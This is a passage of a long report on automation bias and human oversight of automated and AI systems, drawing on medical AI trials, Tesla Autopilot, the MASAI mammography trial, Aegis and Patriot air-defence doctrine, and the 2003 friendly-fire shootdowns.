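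Medical experiments measure the harm more directly. In the controlled studies Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. When researchers gave junior doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent. In a large randomised study using written cases, an accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model's output included explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

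Good advice can also improve accuracy substantially. In a trial on chest-pain cases, assistance from GPT-4, a 2023 model, raised clinicians' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent in one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent in another. Clinicians may do better with good advice and worse with bad advice for the same reason, which is that they trust the machine. A hospital that wants the benefit without the harm has to help them tell good advice from bad.

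### Human and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better on its own, people or AI, by 0.23.

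The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One team of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
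|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Those who identified birds well could often tell when the AI had misidentified one, whereas people who could hardly recognise a fake review had no good way to decide whether to rely on themselves or the AI. This is a problem for human oversight as a safeguard, because organisations are most tempted to adopt an AI when it outperforms their staff, and those staff are then poorly placed to correct it.

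Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

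AI agents did nearly all the work on the update, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The update also included only peer-reviewed work, which probably leaves out most experiments with the newest models. Still, the agreement between the two reviews makes it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to older AI.

Both reviews measure average performance on tasks that researchers chose, and an average can hide a rare error that a person would have caught, so neither review shows that organisations should remove the human. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways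 too.

### Whether the skill fades

A study of medical AI has tested Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after.

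The same 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, performed both sets of examinations. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result a surprise and suspected over-reliance on AI, according to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025). Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability, so they may have started looking less carefully. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other explanations are possible. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted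 for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

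| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually. It also would not have detected a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, both results could be right.

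*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. For now, the evidence that people follow wrong advice is much stronger than the evidence that using AI makes them less skilled.

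### Tesla's untrained drivers

The pilots and doctors in these studies were professionals, but Tesla sells driver assistance to anyone who can buy the car. Its Autopilot software can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times, as with the package Tesla markets as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Kahn and colleagues (2024) describe what happened when drivers did not supervise the software.

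The first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States happened in 2016, when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and the car hit the trailer. The car's driver, who died, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks before the crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tested the system and written in an email that he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". He understood the rule, so more information about it would not have helped him.

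The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These counts show that drivers repeatedly failed at a task the design depended on. Determining whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall would require a comparison with similar journeys without it.

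In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering feature, Autosteer, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not require training, and drivers could skip the written summary. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation into Autosteer and the update.

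More prominent alerts do little for drivers who already ignore alerts. Suspension is more promising because it doesn't rely on the driver's attention, although it takes effect only after repeated lapses. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. Tesla's designers can't influence the trust a driver develops in a previous car.

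### Developers, integrators and commanders

The operator depends on decisions that other people made earlier. Müller and colleagues divide these people into developers, integrators and users. Developers include software engineers and data scientists. Integrators include project managers, lawyers and specialists in human factors. In decisions about going to war, the users are political and military leaders and their advisers. Some people belong to more than one group.

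An earlier version of the Müller and colleagues article describes what integrators should do at each stage. They join the first discussions, where they can tell political leaders what is feasible and developers how the system will be used. They then help to choose the training data, fit the tested model into the existing decision process and make sure its output adds to what human analysts already provide, and users get their training at this stage. Afterwards the organisation still has to maintain the system and plan how to work without it in case of a shutdown. Much of this work determines whether a user will later have other information and enough time to question the machine.

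Müller and colleagues illustrate what happens without integrators with a group chat on the messaging app Signal, in which senior US officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen. One official's phone had stored a journalist's number under the wrong name after an automatic contact suggestion, so the journalist joined the group even though the encryption worked. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger, but that assumes the officials would have consulted them before using an app already on their phones.

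Leaders who use AI to decide whether to go to war find it especially hard to learn when to doubt it. Participants in the aircraft experiment found out after each practice round whether they had been right. A leader who orders a pre-emptive strike because an AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack may never find out whether the attack was coming.

Commanders also affect how well their subordinates can correct a machine, because they set shifts and deadlines and decide whether subordinates may object. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible for them. Testing the soldiers for automation bias would not identify this cause.

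### How much training and selection help

Armed forces have much more control over their operators than a carmaker has over its customers. Kahn therefore thinks they could become better than companies at managing these risks, through training, testing and rules.

The best evidence for this comes from the West Point experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. In 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who study military technology and receive some instruction in AI, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier public survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers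 estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training did not reduce unwarranted distrust. This figure may be unreliable, because the number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they included rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having rejected its advice.

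The experiment also doesn't show that training caused the cadets' advantage. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the public had taken its survey three years earlier. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and skill in the practice rounds, and neither had a significant effect, so something other than AI lessons may have made the cadets harder to mislead. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a danger that the AI had missed.

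Stein's review suggests which kinds of training work. Pilots benefit more from experiencing deliberate automation failures than from warnings that failures are possible. People who feel personally accountable make fewer errors of both kinds, but just following a checking procedure doesn't give the same protection. Experts are less vulnerable than novices. None of these measures eliminates the bias, and training can encourage it, as it did for the Patriot missile crews of 2003.

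Reducing the operator's workload is a less certain remedy, because the pilots whose automation gave them less to do also watched their instruments less. Leaving the operator a substantial part of the task looks more promising, though the evidence is still only correlational.

Organisations can also select operators who do the task well without help. In the multi-country experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. The bird experiment suggests that people who are good at the task are also better at choosing when to overrule the machine. But Bainbridge noticed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually learned the job by hand, and that the plant relied on skills their successors might never acquire. An organisation that selects for unaided skill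 will eventually have to give people somewhere to learn it.

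## Doctrine: how purpose, rules and procedures shape what the system does

Even skilled operators must work within decisions other people make about what the machine is for, when it runs and who may overrule it. At a swimming pool where a camera system sounds an alarm if a swimmer stops moving, the manager makes those decisions and the lifeguards have to follow them.

Doctrine affects safety by setting the system's purpose, the machine's defaults and thresholds, the time and staff available for each decision, and people's authority to stop the machine.

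### Four effects on machine and operator

People turn a system's purpose into a machine setting when they decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose the pool's software estimates a probability *p* that a motionless swimmer is in trouble. If a missed emergency causes a loss *M* and a false alarm causes a loss *F*, the expected loss is *pM* without an alarm and (1 − *p*)*F* with one. The alarm is worth sounding when *pM* is larger, which means when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

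A manager who considers a missed emergency 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 1 per cent. A manager who is tired of complaints about noise, and in effect treats a missed emergency as only 9 times as bad, would set the threshold at 10 per cent. At that threshold, the same cameras would raise no alarm for a swimmer with a 5 per cent chance of being in trouble. The measure of success also affects the lifeguards. If the manager judges them on how quickly they clear alarms, they will probably learn to clear them after only a glance.

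Defaults determine what happens when nobody acts. If the crew of an air-defence system is distracted, semi-automatic mode lets an incoming missile through, while automatic mode fires at whatever meets its criteria, including a misidentified friendly aircraft. Choosing a mode is partly choosing which of these errors to risk. A cautious default can also fail even when crews must approve each shot, as it did in 2003 when Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode approved wrong targets.

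The US armed forces may be moving towards letting AI initiate actions in targeting. They revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because a person who monitors is in some sense in the loop. But an action that now needs a person to start it could then go ahead while that person was not paying attention.

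A threshold can change with the situation while the machine stays the same. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) models the team that handles air defence on a ship with the Aegis combat system. Each simulated decision-maker adds up the evidence about an aircraft and compares the total score with thresholds that depend on the current threat level. An aircraft scoring 470 is classified as neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. Whoever declares the threat level can therefore change an aircraft's classification from neutral to hostile without any new information about it.

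Lower thresholds also create more work for staff. If a machine produces 40 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly, one person needs 80 minutes to check an hour's alerts. The organisation can add a second person, cut each check to 90 seconds or leave some alerts unchecked.

A simulation by Calfee, a US Navy lieutenant, illustrates the effect of long shifts. In it, a rested expert performs a task successfully with probability 0.9, and a rested beginner with probability 0.7. Exhaustion, which sets in after more than six hours on a demanding watch, subtracts 0.2. A rule that keeps experts on such a watch for longer than that therefore reduces them to the level of rested beginners. Calfee found little data, so he based these values largely on the opinions of air-defence experts he interviewed.

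Authority to stop the machine is useful only to someone who can recognise a problem in time. A lifeguard who has to phone the manager before closing the pool may act too late. The machine must also have a safe state to stop in. Switching off the pool's cameras is harmless while lifeguards are watching the water, but an autopilot that disengages in mid-flight can leave the crew with an aircraft they are not ready to fly, as happened on Air France 447. Sometimes it is safer to withhold the authority, as the US Navy does with F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch.

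### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis crews enter part of their doctrine into the machine. The watch team chooses parameters in advance, such as range, speed and altitude, and the system acts on every contact that fits them. Calfee describes five kinds of doctrine statement. IFF ("identification friend or foe") is a radio system that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply, and SM (Standard Missile) is the ship's main air-defence missile.

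| Statement | What the machine does | What it leaves to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries aircraft within set ranges and bearings | Judging what the replies mean |
| Identification | Labels a contact, for example as friend, unknown or hostile | Correcting wrong labels |
| Drop-Track | Removes contacts that look like radar clutter | Noticing if a real aircraft has gone |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and prepares to engage them | Deciding whether to fire |
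| Auto-Special | Engages and fires | Halting the engagement |

Kahn and colleagues, whose comparison of Aegis and Patriot draws partly on Calfee's thesis, add that crews can activate the IFF, Identification and Drop-Track statements individually or together. With all three active, the system has queried and labelled contacts, and dropped some, before a sailor looks at the screen. This saves a lot of work when the sky is crowded, but it also makes the sailors' view of the situation depend on the parameters they chose earlier.

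Drop-Track, which sounds like the most harmless of the five, could remove a small, slow drone from the display if its parameters define clutter too broadly. The crew would then have no reason to look for the drone. Auto-Special is far more dangerous in principle, but the crew at least knows when a missile leaves the ship.

According to Calfee, crews typically use the Identification statement to pick out neutral aircraft such as airliners, whose speed, height and course are fairly predictable. Airliners that leave their usual routes are the most likely to alarm a crew, but the statement helps least with them because they may no longer fit its parameters.

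The two missile statements are meant for threats that approach fast or that the crew detects late, when people would be too slow or make mistakes under pressure. With Auto-Special active, people still decide what the ship fires at, but in advance and for a whole class of contacts. They have more time to think than they would during an attack, but less information about the particular aircraft. If they choose a parameter badly, the error will apply to every contact that fits.

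### Who reads which mammogram

A Swedish trial of breast screening tested a procedure for using AI far more rigorously than anyone has publicly tested Aegis doctrine. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

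Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

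| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls for further examination | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings (about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1), and false positives did not rise significantly. For an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

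The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that the new procedure reduces them. The trial was designed to show that the procedure is not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

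The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Screen-detected and interval cancers together total about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Since the women were assigned at random, the groups probably had similar numbers of tumours at the start, so many of the 65 or so extra diagnoses are likely to be cancers that standard screening would have found later or that would never have caused illness. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits earlier detection, but the results so far can't show how many women benefited.

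MASAI tested the scores, the marks on the images and the reading rule as a package. No group combined the marks with two radiologists reading every examination, so it is impossible to say how much each part contributed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different procedure, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a preset AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI was therefore an extra check on both radiologists, whereas MASAI used it to decide which examinations a second radiologist should read.

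A clinic that adopts the MASAI procedure still has to decide what to do with the time it saves. Jessie Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), suggested that radiologists could spend it on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A manager could instead raise each radiologist's daily quota, and the trial's results might then no longer apply.

### What current rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 text covers technology, people and doctrine. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and give feedback on the system's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Paul Scharre, in notes on the revised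 text published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), linked the demand for transparent and explainable technology to the difficulty of explaining what deep neural networks do.

The directive is due for revision. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in early June ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the version of the Bloomberg story in Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September 2026, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it still applies.

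Britain's rules come closest to the combined view. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system in a given context, which includes the task, the human involvement and the environment. Its definition of "software" covers operating procedures and user manuals as well as code, much like the "software" in aviation's SHEL model. When an AI advises an operator, the document says the project team should identify other sources of the same information to understand how much influence the AI has. This addresses the problem of operators having nothing to check the AI against, but the wording is "should", while many of the document's other requirements use "must".

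US Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 (2025), on artificial intelligence, is less binding than a directive. Air Force doctrine guides commanders' judgement, and they may depart from it when circumstances require.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

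| Rule | Technology | People | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Clear interface, status feedback, auditable technology | Trained operators who use the weapon with appropriate care | Procedures to activate and deactivate functions |
| JSP 936 | Reliable, robust and secure systems | Relevant people who understand the system and its outputs | Clear human responsibility throughout the system's life |
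| Article 14 | Tools for oversight, including a way to stop | Overseers who know the system's limits | Oversight measures that the provider builds in or the user organisation carries out |

Article 14 also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, though the evidence on pilots and Tesla drivers suggests that awareness is probably the weakest remedy available. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. This is one of the few places where a general AI law specifies the number of staff. None of the requirements in the table sets a minimum time for a decision.

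### How doctrine fails

Some doctrine fails because nobody updates the rules when the technology changes. In a Norwegian study of past mammography examinations, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. Under the MASAI rule, the update would roughly halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist reads, without anyone changing the procedure. This change looks helpful, but another update could just as easily move cancers out of the top category, and a clinic that never rechecks its threshold would not find out.

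The terms that rules depend on can become outdated too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need an update. The revised targeting doctrine has a more obvious gap. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, Bloomberg reported, but does not supply them.

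Organisations also copy doctrine from an older system or from another organisation. A clinic that adopted MASAI's rule with different software would assume that a score of 10 means the same thing in both products. Such an assumption can be wrong, as with the sepsis model, where a threshold that suited Atlanta would have missed too many patients in Michigan. JSP 936 is meant to prevent this mistake when the armed forces buy civilian robots and autonomous vehicles. Buyers must identify what it calls the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use, and test the AI for any drop in performance.

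Other rules are written down but not followed in practice. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way if the plane's new flight-control software activated wrongly. Pilots could override the software, but Kahn and colleagues report that on the three flights US investigators examined, the pilots' responses differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

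Kahn and colleagues recommend reviewing policies regularly and updating them as technology changes. This should help with outdated rules, but less with rules that people don't follow in practice, because a reviewer who reads the manual will find nothing wrong with it. To find those, the reviewer would have to watch people at work or test them with an unannounced failure in a simulator.

### Rules and judgement

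More detailed rules, the obvious response to these failures, can remove the judgement they are meant to protect. No one can foresee every case, and people who follow a script all day get little practice at recognising when it doesn't fit. They also have a personal reason to stick to it, since following a bad procedure gives them an excuse, while they will have to answer for a departure that turns out to be wrong. Stein found that merely following a checking procedure gives less protection than feeling accountable, which supports this objection.

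The objection applies much more strongly to rules that prescribe a conclusion, such as an instruction to treat any aircraft that gives no IFF reply as hostile, than to rules that leave the conclusion to people. MASAI's rule determined how many radiologists looked at an examination and left them to decide whether they saw cancer. A rule can similarly guarantee an analyst ten minutes and a second source of information before a decision, or protect a junior officer who refuses to approve one. Without such rules, a busy organisation tends to use up the time and staff that judgement needs.

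This reply works less well when there is no time to deliberate. A crew with a few seconds before a missile hits can't weigh the evidence, so a prescribed conclusion may be the best available. People then have to exercise judgement beforehand, when the watch team sets the parameters, and afterwards, when someone checks whether the parameters were right. For slower decisions, an organisation can look at how often its staff override the machine's recommendations and what happens when they do. If they never override them, either the machine is extremely good or the approval step has become a formality. Including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in training would help to show which.

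## How the three failed together: Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three airmen. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Faults in the equipment, the training and the rules all contributed to the Patriot losses, which are the better documented of the two cases.

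### Automatic mode from the Cold War to Iraq

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history of the Patriot system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He once asked one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of its automatic mode came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

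Safeguard's operators gave permission to fight, and the computer did almost everything after that. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war hesitation could do more harm than a mistaken shot. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify what it is tracking. Its automatic mode was also mostly all-or-none, so once it was running, operators had few points where they could influence its decisions.

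Before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, some people in the service wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Studies Hawley worked on found that the algorithms were too "brittle" against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Under the first guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode. The Army kept it because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

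The Army changed its mind about automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. By the time of the war, it had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq was firing. These engagements were too fast and complicated for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. Experts have disputed how many Scuds they hit, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. But the Army was very pleased with the result and came to rely on the mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper advising caution, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic was the default in the Army's manual.

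Missile defence was a good reason to use automatic mode, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training, as if a more automated system needed less expertise. The training emphasised what the Army's board of inquiry later called "rote drills". Crews who carried out the drills correctly could join their unit's rotation, though they had little practice with situations the drills didn't cover. Hawley argues that operators trained this way become brittle in the same sense as the algorithms. If so, they are likely to fail in the same unusual situations as the machine.

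In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, site of the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report Vane's concern about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley had warned the Army twelve years earlier, so he has an interest in showing that it ignored good advice. But a British inquiry and an American review panel also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

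### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, the identification radio, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, instantly killing its two crew members.

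The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, reached the same conclusion and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including these:

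| Factor | Component | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault | Technology | A reply to the battery's encrypted query would have prevented the engagement |
| Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad | Technology and doctrine | A Tornado descending to land met them |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | Doctrine | The crew lost a second way to identify the aircraft |
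| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Technology | The crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace |
| The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | People and doctrine | If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| Planners had not considered the Patriot batteries when they set return routes | Doctrine | The Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route |

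Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The inquiry's most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered an IFF query at any point in the mission.

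The broad criteria are harder to assign to one component. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, while the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An engineer checking the software against those criteria would have found that it classified the Tornado correctly. The mistake was using the same definition of a threat everywhere. The crew's training had the same weakness, because it focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on false alarms.

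Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of the Tornado shootdown fits this, since the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. Requiring approval did little to protect the aircraft because the people giving it had learned to act fast and had almost nothing to check the machine against.

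### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the 30-day campaign and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

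Patriot made nine correct engagements and two wrong ones, so 18 per cent of the targets it engaged were friendly. The error rate per flight was only about 1 in 20,000. That rate is rough, because many flights probably never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several. The Board thought the batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. As with the trucks on farmland, the share of errors was high because real targets were rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of its engagements.

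The Board considered Patriot's operating protocol a poor match for this war. The protocol was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board also criticised the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

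The Board and Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents, while Hawley counts only the two in which Patriot shot down an aircraft. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircraft's crew believed was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had wrongly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. This also explains why Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft and targeted a third. All three deaths occurred in the two shootdowns.

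### The F-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This changed the procedure but not the software. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

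On 2 April, eleven days after the first shootdown, two F-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings, and Hawley adds what was happening inside the Patriot units. Neither account gives clock times, but together they suggest this order of events:

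1. A Patriot battery detected what it took for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre.
2. The command centre designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also detected a missile. Its crew decided that they and the unit they were defending were the target.
4. Operators at both batteries and the command centre grew more confident that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.
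5. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
6. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
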